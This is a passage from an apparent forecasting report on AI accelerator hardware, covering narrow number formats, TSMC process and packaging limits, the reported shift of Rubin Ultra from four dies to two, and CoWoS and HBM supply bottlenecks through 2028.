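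Measured by TPP, the GB300 offered about 3.7 times the performance per dollar of the A100, which is growth of about 30% a year over five years. But the GB300's TPP in BF16 is two-thirds of its TPP in FP4. Measured in BF16, the gain falls to 3.7 / 1.5, or about 2.5 times, which is about 20% a year. About a third of the annual growth rate therefore came from giving FP4 more than its proportional share of the hardware.

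TPP also understates some gains, because it gives no credit for moving to a narrower format. A developer who trains in BF16 on an H100 gets four times as many operations per second on Rubin by staying with BF16, 18 times as many by switching to FP8, and 35 times as many by switching to FP4. TPP rises about ninefold, which matches only the gain for a developer who uses FP8 on both chips. Forecasters should therefore record the format developers use alongside the TPP.

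### How far number formats can shrink

Accelerators have gone from 16 bits to 4 bits in two halvings, and only two more are possible before a value has a single bit. If throughput doubled with each halving, the remaining gain would be at most fourfold. Loss of accuracy is likely to end the halving earlier.

A standard FP4 value has one bit for its sign, two for its exponent and one for its fraction. It can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover a wider range, NVIDIA's NVFP4 format divides numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit scale, which the chip multiplies by all 16 values. The scale adds half a bit per value, so each value takes up about 4.5 bits. NVIDIA says inference accuracy with NVFP4 is often within about 1% of FP8, while memory use falls by a factor of about 1.8.

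A 2-bit format would have only four possible values, and the same scales would take up a fifth of the storage instead of a ninth. Smaller blocks would improve accuracy but increase this overhead. None of the five chips in the table offers floating-point arithmetic below 4 bits.

Training in 4 bits is harder than inference because rounding can erase the many small updates to a model. The best-known evidence that it can work comes from NVIDIA, which reported in 2025 that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of the arithmetic in NVFP4. The model scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the same as a version that NVIDIA trained in FP8. NVIDIA had to keep some sensitive layers in 16-bit precision and use special rounding methods. The result makes FP4 training plausible, but leading models are much larger, and NVIDIA sells the hardware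 it tested.

NVIDIA projects that Rubin could train a 10-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200. Even a full switch to FP4 on both machines would explain only a 3.5-fold reduction. The rest of the fourfold reduction would have to come from memory, links or better use of the hardware.

Rubin can also store a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, in about 3 bits each. Ibarra and colleagues explain that the chip divides the weights into blocks of 512 and keeps a table of eight 8-bit values for each block. Each weight is stored as a 3-bit index into that table. The table takes 64 bits, which adds 0.125 bits for each weight, so the total is 3.125 bits per weight.

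This saves memory but not arithmetic, because the chip looks up each value and then multiplies in FP8, at half the peak rate of FP4. For Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the weights would shrink from about 1,490 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format to 1,090. They would then fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six. A system serving few users at once spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so 27% fewer bytes could make it up to 1.36 times as fast. When a system serves many users and arithmetic is the limit, FP4 would be the better choice.

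So the lookup table is better evidence for smaller storage than for faster arithmetic. It also has an accuracy problem. Its eight values can be placed where the weights are most common, but 512 weights share them, while NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16 weights.

Narrower formats also shift the bottleneck to other operations. Language models use softmax, an operation that requires many exponentials, to decide how much attention to give each part of a text. From the H100 to GB200, FP8 throughput rose 2.5-fold, but the rate of computing exponentials rose only 11%. NVIDIA then had to double that rate on GB300 to keep softmax from holding back the faster matrix units. Each further gain in matrix arithmetic will require similar additions to circuits that don't contribute to peak throughput.

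Memory bandwidth has roughly kept up with 16-bit arithmetic but has fallen behind FP4 arithmetic. In BF16, the number of operations a chip can perform for each byte it reads was about 200 on the A100, 300 on the H100 and GB200, and 200 again on Rubin. In FP4, the ratio rose from 1,250 on GB200 to about 1,800 on Rubin. A byte holds four times as many FP4 values as BF16 values, which offsets most of the difference between the formats, but the gap still grows whenever designers add narrow-format circuits faster than bandwidth.

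### What new manufacturing processes offer

Better transistors are the most dependable source of gains, although they now arrive more slowly. TSMC said that its 3-nanometre process, which Rubin uses, would fit up to 70% more logic into the same area than its 5-nanometre process, the family to which 4N and 4NP belong. Its announcements from 2024 and 2025 promise less for the next processes:

| TSMC process | Compared with | Density | Speed at the same power or voltage | Power at the same speed |
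|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E (3 nm) | More than 15% higher | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower |
| A16 | N2P (improved N2) | Up to 10% higher | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower |
| A14 | N2 | More than 20% higher, logic only | Up to 15% higher | Up to 30% lower |

N2 entered volume production at the end of 2025, and TSMC plans A14 for 2028. The density figures for N2 and A16 assume a typical mix of logic, memory and other circuits.

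A chip that moved from Rubin's process to A16 would be about 1.15 × 1.10 = 1.27 times as dense. If it also used the full gain in speed, its throughput per square millimetre would rise by a further factor of 1.19 to 1.27, for a total of 1.5 to 1.6. Spread over two years, that is 23% to 27% a year. The chip would also draw more power, because more transistors would switch in the same area.

If a designer kept the speed constant, the two process steps together would cut the power for the same work by 36% to 44%, so each watt would support 1.6 to 1.8 times as many operations. These are TSMC's projections for isolated circuits, and a finished accelerator also uses energy for memory and links. Still, they suggest that new processes will help sites with limited power more than chips with limited area.

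On-chip memory has benefited least. Accelerators hold the data they are processing in SRAM, a fast memory on the compute die. In TSMC's processes, the area of an SRAM cell, which stores one bit, fell from 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nanometres to 0.021 at 5 nanometres, then stayed at 0.021 in N3E, the main version of the 3-nanometre process. SRAM in N2, the 2-nanometre process, is only about a tenth denser.

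The reason is that each cell relies on a balance between matched transistors. In a standard six-transistor cell, four transistors form a loop that holds the bit, and the other two connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing. Small random differences between neighbouring transistors matter more as the transistors shrink, and if the differences are too large, the cell can lose its bit when the chip reads it. Engineers also shrank SRAM aggressively long ago, using the smallest transistors and special layout rules, so many of the methods that still save space in logic can't make SRAM any smaller.

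Accelerators need more SRAM as they get faster. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin increased the combined size of the two main working memories in each processing block from 484 to 616 kibibytes. Rubin also has 224 blocks instead of 160, so the total grew about 1.8-fold, slightly more than the number of transistors. If SRAM cells stay the same size while logic shrinks, memory will take up a growing share of each die and leave less room for arithmetic.

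Stacking dies could relieve this pressure, because designers could put memory on a separate layer made with an older, cheaper process. Ibarra and colleagues expect NVIDIA's generation after Rubin, called Feynman, to use stacking similar to AMD's. The switch to stacking would bring a substantial one-time gain, and later gains would depend on adding more layers and removing their heat.

### Can specialisation keep finding new gains?

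A forecaster might object that anyone who had declared specialisation finished after the gains of 2017, 2022 or 2024 would have been wrong within about five years. In 2017, NVIDIA's V100 introduced tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices directly. In Epoch AI's data, the V100's tensor cores are about four times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as its ordinary units. FP8 followed in 2022, FP4 in 2024 and the reassignment of circuits in 2025 and 2026.

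The factor table partly supports this objection. Specialisation contributed to every step, and its contribution has not declined since the H100. It has added about a factor of two per generation, with 2 from FP4 on GB200 and then 2.19 from reassigned circuits on GB300 and Rubin combined.

But the newer gains help fewer users. Tensor cores sped up 16-bit work that developers were already doing. FP8 and FP4 required them to change how they train and run models, and the reassignment on GB300 helped only those who had already moved to FP4. The room for further gains is also easier to measure than it was in 2017. Number formats can halve in width at most twice more, and designers have already cut back the formats that AI developers do not need, so new gains will have to come from a different kind of specialisation.

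One candidate is to use different chips for different stages of inference. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU keeps data in SRAM instead of HBM. StorageReview's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) gives its memory bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second, several times Rubin's. That bandwidth suits the stage in which a model generates its answer one token at a time. NVIDIA projects that adding racks of these chips to Rubin racks could raise throughput per megawatt up to 35-fold for models with trillions of parameters.

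That would be another large gain from specialisation, but each LPU holds only 500 megabytes, compared with Rubin's 288 gigabytes. Storing one trillion weights at 4.5 bits each would take about 1,125 LPUs, or more than four racks of 256. Because the design depends on SRAM, it will gain little capacity from new manufacturing processes. The 35-fold figure is a vendor's projection for a favourable type of work and does not apply to training.

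A reasonable forecast separates steady gains from occasional jumps. BF16 throughput per die doubled in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, or 19% a year. Comparing the 16-bit performance per dollar of the A100 and GB300 gives a similar rate, and the improvements TSMC promises for its processes up to A16 imply a slightly higher one. A fair estimate is that better transistors can keep raising performance per dollar by about 20% a year, provided that the price of silicon does not rise enough to cancel the gain.

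At 20% a year, performance per dollar would grow 2.5-fold from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. At 40% a year, it would grow 5.4-fold, so specialisation, lower margins or a shift to cheaper chips would have to supply another factor of 2.2. Specialisation has produced gains of that size in a single generation, so 40% remains possible. But it would require either at least one more gain that is not yet in the specifications of any chip on sale, or much wider use of the gains that already are.

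## Judging how large a package can become

New manufacturing processes raise the throughput of each die slowly, so designers have sought faster gains by putting more silicon in each package. NVIDIA doubled the silicon in each GPU by giving Blackwell a second die, and it planned to double it again in 2027 with Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin. In 2026 analysts and journalists reported that NVIDIA had abandoned the larger design because of problems making the package. A forecaster needs to know whether such a failure only limits the performance of each device or also lowers performance per dollar.

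### Why designers join dies

Because no die can exceed the reticle limit, a buyer who needs more silicon must use more dies, either in separate packages or joined in one. Joining them in one package keeps the wires between them only millimetres long, so the designer can use thousands of wires at low power. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell's two dies exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, nearly three times the 3.6 terabytes per second that NVLink gives each Rubin GPU. This bandwidth lets software treat the pair as one processor. A second die also makes room for more memory, because each HBM stack needs its own section of die edge to connect to.

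TSMC's two main versions of CoWoS carry those wires differently. CoWoS-S uses the one-piece silicon interposer, which is limited to 3.3 reticles and has to be printed by stitching several exposures together. CoWoS-L uses the moulded layer, with silicon bridges only where two dies, or a die and a memory stack, need the densest connections. Each bridge is easy to print, so the whole interposer can grow much larger.

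Designers could replace the silicon with organic material, as TSMC does in CoWoS-R, a cheaper version of CoWoS. But the wiring then has to be much coarser, which makes the layout harder (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*).

The largest CoWoS package that TSMC planned to mass-produce in 2026 measures 5.5 reticles, according to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026). TSMC said at the symposium that it expects to start making 14-reticle packages with 20 memory stacks in 2028, and a version with 24 stacks in 2029. These sizes include the area under the memory and the gaps between parts. For example, Rubin has at most two reticles of compute silicon, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors*, which relays a financial analyst's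 post, puts its package at four reticles.

### How a large package bends

Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, while the organic board under a package expands by roughly 15. Solder joins the two and hardens at around 220 °C. As a 90-millimetre package cools from that temperature to room temperature, the board shrinks by about 0.27 millimetres, while a sheet of silicon that wide would shrink by about 0.05. The solder stops the layers from sliding past each other, so the stack bends like the two-metal strip in a thermostat.

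Size makes this worse quickly. If a package of width L bends into an arc of radius R, its middle rises above its edges by about:

h = L² / (8R)

For a square package, L² is the area, so doubling the area doubles the bow at the same curvature. With an assumed radius of curvature of 10 metres, a four-reticle package would bow by 43 micrometres, an eight-reticle package by 86 and a 14-reticle package by 150. Real packages bend less evenly because dies, memory stacks and bare moulding alternate across the surface and pull by different amounts, so a large package can warp in several directions at once.

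The connections tolerate very little deformation. Intel's Granite Rapids server processors have solder bumps 45 micrometres apart, and Ahmad and colleagues report that the company is moving to 35. Hardwareluxx's *Quad-Die-Package* notes that a deformation of a few micrometres can stop some chips from making full contact with the layer below. Connections that survive assembly can still fail later, because the package heats and cools as its workload changes, and each cycle strains the joints.

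### How yield falls as parts are added

More parts also mean more chances to ruin a package. If each placement succeeds with probability p, and a package with n parts works only when all of them succeed, the share of good packages is:

Y = pⁿ

If p is 99%, about 90% of packages with 10 parts work, compared with about 82% of packages with 20. Rubin's two compute dies and eight memory stacks make 10 parts, and a package twice that size would have 20. Because every failed package wastes its parts, the larger package would cost about 11% more per working die.

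The 99% success rate per placement is only an illustration. TSMC claims a 98% yield for its 5.5-reticle packages. If each has about 10 parts, every placement must succeed 99.8% of the time. At the same rate, a 20-part package would still yield 96%, so adding parts would be a minor problem. Chang and Chao mention a reported yield of about 90% for Intel's competing process, which is closer to the illustration.

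The formula assumes that a part is as easy to attach to a large package as to a small one. Warping makes this assumption false, because a bowed interposer can spoil many connections at once. A manufacturer with a 98% yield at one size may therefore get almost no working packages at twice the size, a drop that can't be predicted from the number of parts.

### The redesign of Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA announced Rubin Ultra in March 2025. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* described a package with four reticle-sized compute dies, one terabyte of HBM4E memory and 100 petaflops of FP4 performance, due in the second half of 2027. Most accounts list 16 memory stacks. It was in effect two Rubins in one package, with more memory in each stack.

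NVIDIA still planned to use four dies when it displayed a server tray for the chip in March 2026. In *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, Tom's Hardware inferred that the package relied on a new technology but could not tell which.

Doubts surfaced within weeks. On 31 March, Hardwareluxx relayed a report that NVIDIA would make only a two-die version, and mentioned speculation that warping was the cause. A day later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which said TSMC's production plans were already based on two dies. According to the newspaper, four dies would have needed a package of 7.5 to 8 reticles, which would have greatly reduced yield and raised cost.

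At the end of June, SemiAnalysis said that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die GPU in favour of a two-die one. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, attributed the change to "manufacturing execution concerns", which could mean warping, low yield or both.

The most detailed explanation came in August from 大原 (2026), *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相! 180層CoWoS-Lの歪曲トラブルと、急造ラックNVL576に透ける苦肉の策*, a column on the Japanese technology site ASCII. It cites several unnamed sources who said a first prototype failed in early 2026 and a revised one failed after March. Reportedly, the interposer bent in several directions, dies came away from the wiring, and wiring layers inside the interposer separated.

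This fits the physics, but some details look doubtful. The column gives the chip eight memory stacks instead of 16. It also reports 180 wiring layers in the interposer, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe a Samsung proposal that needs only eight layers for the same type of memory.

Sources also disagree about the size of the interposer. 大原 says NVIDIA planned to use a 9.5-reticle version of CoWoS-L, while Commercial Times gives 7.5 to 8 reticles. Both could be right if 9.5 was the most that TSMC's process allowed and the design used less. Doubling Rubin's four reticles would also give eight.

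It is even less clear which variants NVIDIA built. Wccftech wrote that NVIDIA would preserve the promised performance with a "2+2" layout, in which two-die chips sit side by side on a circuit board. blogspan's *Nvidia Rubin Ultra*, a German blog post, says that warping made both the original four-die chip and a 2+2 design unworkable. The term may refer to different designs in the two reports. Hardwareluxx uses it for two joined pairs inside a single package, which could warp like any other large package. Separate packages on a board would avoid that problem.

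NVIDIA has not settled the matter. When Tom's Hardware asked in July about a reported delay to Kyber, the rack intended for Rubin Ultra, a representative replied only, "Our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) noted that this could mean the original roadmap or one NVIDIA had already revised. In November, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the roadmap was "on track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), but neither statement included a number of dies.

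Another announcement that month suggests NVIDIA may have postponed large packages rather than abandoned them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) reports that a version of Rubin for scientific computing, due in 2028, will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, NVIDIA's general-purpose arithmetic units. Rubin has 28,672 on two dies, so four such dies would have 57,344. Tom's Hardware infers that the new chip may have four dies, but NVIDIA has not described its layout.

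The two-die Rubin Ultra is likely but unconfirmed. Commercial Times and SemiAnalysis reported it three months apart, but they may share sources. The evidence that warping led to the two-die design is weaker, since it comes from speculation and unnamed sources.

### Remedies and when they could arrive

TSMC's main successor to CoWoS is CoPoS, short for "chip on panel on substrate". It replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less material at the edges. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects the share of usable area to rise from about 65% to over 90%, according to *郭明錤：台積電CoPoS封裝2028下半年量產 輝達Feynman晶片將率先採用* on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. He says CoPoS is aimed at packages larger than 9.5 reticles.

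The saving depends on how well the packages fill the wafer or panel. The table below shows how many square packages fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer and on the two panel sizes given in reports about CoPoS, ignoring margins and gaps. The percentages show the share of the area used.

| Package | Round wafer, 300 mm | Panel, 310 × 310 mm | Panel, 510 × 515 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 reticles (90 mm square) | 5 (58%) | 9 (76%) | 25 (78%) |
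| 14 reticles (110 mm square) | 3 (51%) | 4 (50%) | 16 (73%) |

A small panel uses no more of its area than a wafer does when the packages are 110 millimetres square. But six packages of 100 by 120 millimetres would fit on the same panel and use 75% of its area. Kuo's figure of 90% therefore requires package sizes that suit the panel.

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that larger-scale CoPoS production was two to three years away, according to 聯合新聞網's *韓媒指台積電面板級封裝最快明年量產 業界人士：消息恐有誤*. This suggests a date between mid-2028 and mid-2029, which is consistent with Kuo's forecast of the second half of 2028. In July, Wei said the technology and its yield needed about another year to mature. 聯合新聞網's *台積電CoPoS進度曝光 魏哲家：試驗線建置中、良率約再一年成熟* lists panel warping among the problems still to solve, so large packages may still warp even though panels make them cheaper.

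Glass addresses the bending more directly because it is stiffer than organic board, and manufacturers can choose a composition that expands almost as little as silicon. In the design Kuo describes, a glass core supports the package and carries vertical connections, while layers of organic film on both sides hold the fine wiring. The manufacturer has to make thousands of tiny holes in the glass and fill them with copper without cracking it. 聯合新聞網's *國際半導體展 聚焦CoPoS和面板級封裝量產進展* says that the yield of CoPoS depends partly on this step, so glass is unlikely to solve the bending problem in large packages before 2028.

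Intel's EMIB avoids a full interposer by embedding small silicon bridges in the board. A new version, EMIB-T, also sends power up through the bridges, which Intel claims cuts voltage losses by 68% to 80%. Ahmad and colleagues expect Google to use it for a future TPU and call it the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large packages. Intel has validated its 35-micrometre connections on packages with two reticles of silicon and aims to certify 4.5 reticles by the end of 2026. Its 240-millimetre test package, about 67 reticles in area, was badly warped when SemiAnalysis saw it at a conference. EMIB-T could therefore support a four-die accelerator soon, but it has not removed the limit on package size.

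Stacking dies vertically adds silicon without making the package wider. TSMC's process for this, SoIC, bonds the copper contacts of one die directly to those of another. NVIDIA could start stacking GPU dies with Feynman, planned for 2028, and blogspan names SoIC as a possible method. Heat is the main difficulty, because two layers of busy circuits share one cooling surface.

Ahmad and colleagues report that in a TSMC experiment, a 3.3-reticle test package with a conventional lid could shed 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts of heat at ordinary coolant flows. Rubin already draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, which suggests that conventional lids leave little margin. When TSMC formed tiny pillars on the back of the silicon and ran coolant between them, the package shed 5.3 kilowatts at a higher flow. If that method reaches production, it would help large flat packages as well as stacked ones.

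Feynman will also use custom HBM, which moves some of the memory-control circuits from the compute die into the base of each memory stack. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that such circuits take up about 16% of Rubin's die area. Marvell, which designs custom chips, claims its version shrinks them by about 60%. A reduction of that size would free roughly a tenth of the die for arithmetic without enlarging the package.

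Wafer-scale integration produces the largest processors. The chip company Cerebras uses an almost whole wafer as one processor of about 46,000 square millimetres, or 54 reticles. Every wafer that size has defects, so spare circuits replace the faulty ones. The third generation, released in 2024, holds only 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer, less than a sixth of what a Rubin GPU has in HBM. In 2025 TSMC announced a wafer-sized form of CoWoS with HBM, scheduled for 2027, but a part that large faces the same problems of bending, cooling and power delivery.

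### What a smaller package costs per dollar

A two-die Rubin Ultra would have about half the performance of the four-die design, but it would also need half the compute silicon and half the memory. If each memory stack kept its planned capacity, two of these packages would together match the four-die design's terabyte of memory and 100 petaflops. TrendForce reported that NVIDIA had not cut its total wafer orders, so the redesign need not reduce the total computing power the company sells.

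The effect on compute per dollar depends on what changes when two packages replace one:

relative compute per dollar = u × (Y₂ / Y₄) / (1 + s)

Here u is the share of useful work that remains when some data has to travel over slower links, Y₂ and Y₄ are the yields of the two-die and four-die packages, and s is the extra cost of duplicated items such as network ports and cooling plates. Suppose, again as an illustration, that slower links cost 5% of useful work and duplicated items add 5% to the cost. With the 90% and 82% yields from earlier, compute per dollar would be almost unchanged:

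0.95 × (0.904 / 0.818) / 1.05 ≈ 1.00

With yields of 98% and 96%, it would fall by about 8%. The slower links and duplicated items would have the same effect as before, but the smaller package would avoid less waste. If warping cut the four-die package's yield to 50%, the smaller one would be much better value.

The loss could be larger for models that need constant communication between dies. Doubling the number of packages also uses more ports in a scale-up domain, so a rack built for a fixed number of packages would hold half the planned computing power.

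Delaying a chip can reduce performance per dollar more than changing its design does. If growth of 40% a year depended on a new generation that arrived a year late, buyers during that year would get 29% less performance per dollar than planned (1 − 1/1.4). By switching to a two-die chip, NVIDIA may have avoided such a delay for most of Rubin Ultra's improvements and postponed only those that depend on package size.

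Given TSMC's dates, a forecast of performance per chip should therefore assume another doubling from die count no earlier than 2028 or 2029. Until then, deducting 0% to 10% from a forecast of compute per dollar is enough for most uses. If large packages arrive by 2029, little of that deduction should remain in 2030.

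## Estimating how many packages and memory stacks can be made

Buyers lose little performance per dollar when packages stay small, but manufacturers still have to make enough of them. The number of accelerators they can make depends on which runs out first: advanced logic wafers, CoWoS capacity or HBM.

### Finding the scarcest input

The number of accelerators that a given supply can support is:

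accelerators = Y × min(W × D × y / n, C × P, M / m)

In the first term, which covers logic, W is the number of wafers, D the dies on each, y the share of dies that work and n the compute dies per accelerator. C is the number of CoWoS wafers and P the packages that fit on each. M is the supply of memory and m the memory per accelerator. The packaging yield, Y, applies to all three terms. Epoch AI uses the same relationships in reverse to work out from chip sales how much of each input the industry consumed.

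The example for 2027 is Rubin, which has two compute dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives TSMC's target for 3-nanometre capacity as 165,000 wafers a month. About 65 reticle-sized dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI puts typical die yields at 50% to 85%, with lower yields for larger dies, so the table below assumes 60%. It also assumes that CoWoS capacity rises from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during the year, that 14 four-reticle packages fit on each wafer, and that 98% of packages work.

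Estimates of HBM volume are harder to find. MegaObzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*, which relays a Business Times report, gives 2027 volumes of 20 billion gigabytes for Samsung and 24 billion for SK hynix. The unit is more likely gigabits, since at about $1.50 a gigabit, the entire $35 billion HBM market of 2025 amounted to only 23 billion gigabits.

| Input | Use per Rubin GPU | Supply in 2027 | GPUs if Rubin took all of it |
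|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic wafers | 0.051 | 2.0 million | 38 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 0.071 | 2.0 million | 27 million |
| HBM, excluding Micron | 2,304 gigabits | 44 billion gigabits | 19 million |

On these assumptions, memory runs out first. For memory to match packaging, Micron, the third supplier, would have to deliver about 20 billion gigabits, as much as Samsung. Logic looks plentiful only because the table assumes that every 3-nanometre wafer goes to Rubin. If phones, PCs and other products kept more than half of that supply, logic would be scarcer than the memory in the table.

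### How the bottleneck moved in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimates how much of each input went to the four largest US designers of accelerators: NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Share of global supply | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory.

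The shares measure scarcity differently. Epoch AI divides CoWoS use by estimated capacity, so idle machines would lower the share. It measures HBM supply by what suppliers sold, which excludes unsold memory, so the share could reach 97% even in a glut. Some of the increase in the HBM share came from US export controls, which shut out Chinese buyers after December 2024. Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month. SK hynix and Micron had sold their full output for 2025, which is stronger evidence of a shortage.

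The four designers used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint because designers could outbid phone makers for existing wafers, whereas making more packages or HBM required new production lines.

That advantage is shrinking as AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which supplied only about 37% of advanced wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce says in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺* that AI chips moved to 3 nanometres before most phone and PC processors had moved to 2 nanometres. Capacity rose from around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to 160,000–175,000 in the second quarter, but TrendForce relayed a report that AI demand was still growing faster. On TSMC's October earnings call, C.C. Wei announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, which will not start volume production until the first half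 of 2028.

Epoch AI gives three figures for the four designers' share of CoWoS: roughly 80% to 85% in its launch article, about 87% for 2025 in its methodology, and over 90% in a separate analysis. The lowest figure covers the quarters after the shortage eased, when the share was 83% to 86%. Including the first quarter, when the share was 99%, raises the average for the year to 87%.

The highest figure comes from shifting the supply period back by about eight weeks, the lag between packaging and sale. Because capacity was growing quickly, the earlier period contains only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, compared with about 640,000 in the calendar year. The four designers used about 560,000 wafers, which is 87% of the calendar-year supply and 93% of the midpoint for the earlier period. The two models also treat unfinished chips differently, but the change of period is enough to explain the gap.

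### How fast CoWoS capacity is growing

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so forecasters rely on leaks and outside estimates. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, made one of the earlier forecasts for 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives a later estimate from investors. 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reports a brokerage forecast for 2027 and 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) is based on market talk. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) draws on the Taiwanese site TechNews. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* has the most recent numbers, which are industry estimates.

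| CoWoS wafers per month at TSMC | Published | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | June 2025 | 88,000 | – | – |
| Zeng | March 2026 | 125,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | – | – |
| TrendForce | June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | – | – |
| 聯合新聞網 | June 2026 | – | 180,000 | 220,000 |
| Chen | July 2026 | – | At least 200,000 | – |
| AsiaAI.FYI | September 2026 | 130,000 | – | 260,000 |
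| Tom's Hardware | October 2026 | Over 106,000 | 227,000 | – |

Some of these figures are for the end of the year and others have no stated month, which matters when capacity nearly doubles in a year. Several may also come from the same unnamed sources, so their agreement is weak evidence.

In May, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. That is at least a 19-fold increase, so if capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, it would have been at most about 10,600 in 2022. This is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate of 13,000 to 16,000 at the end of 2023.

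TSMC could process more wafers and still make fewer packages if the packages get larger. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* gives 9.5 reticles as the size of TSMC's largest interposer in 2027. A wafer that holds 14 four-reticle packages has room for only five of that size. If every package grew from four reticles to 9.5 while the number of wafers doubled, TSMC would produce 29% fewer packages, but their total area would rise by 70%. Forecasters should therefore convert wafers into silicon area before they estimate computing power.

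### Other suppliers and supporting equipment

NVIDIA is providing billions of dollars to expand CoWoS packaging outside TSMC, at SPIL, a subsidiary of Taiwan's ASE, according to an anonymous industry executive in a report carried by NDTV. NVIDIA did not comment. TrendForce estimated in June that SPIL, Amkor and other packaging contractors could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026.

Some of this capacity will package chips other than accelerators. According to the brokerage forecast in 聯合新聞網, ASE will expand its own process to 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, but its main projects are processors for NVIDIA and AMD servers and switch chips for Broadcom. That work helps accelerator production indirectly if it frees space on TSMC's lines.

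Intel's EMIB-T could provide the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, according to Taiwanese analysts in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. Even 45,000 is about a fifth of what the brokerage expects from TSMC in 2028. Powertech, another Taiwanese contractor, plans a $400 million joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore to package chips on panels, which could start production in 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that GlobalFoundries will make interposers for TSMC in the United States, also from 2028.

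Tools for new packaging lines now take longer to arrive. Tom's Hardware gives a wait of up to eight months, up from three to six, while Chen gives at least seven to nine. TSMC's Cliff Hou said that by July 2026 the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. A factory that orders late in 2026 may not receive its machines until the middle of 2027, so forecasts for the next half-year are much more reliable than those for 2028.

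Newer chips also occupy testing machines for longer. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip such as the H100, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If both comparisons are with Hopper, a factory would need about twice as many testers for Rubin chips as for the same number of Blackwell chips.

Finished packages also need substrates, the boards underneath them, which contain a glass-fibre cloth called T-glass. TrendForce said in April that both were in short supply. NVIDIA had reserved large amounts early, while Google and others had failed to secure some parts in time. A company missing those parts can ship fewer accelerators than planned even if it has plenty of dies.

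### Why memory supply grows slowly

HBM competes for factory space with ordinary DRAM, the memory in servers and PCs. In 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲*, TrendForce estimates that HBM will take about 30% of DRAM wafers in 2027 but supply only about 13% of the bits. A bit of HBM therefore needs nearly three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM:

(30 / 13) / (70 / 87) ≈ 2.9

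TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027* (2026) forecasts that new factory lines will start ramping up in the second half of 2027 but won't add substantial output until 2028.

In October SK hynix (2026) predicted a longer shortage, with demand exceeding supply through 2030. It told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. This includes orders still under negotiation, since signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

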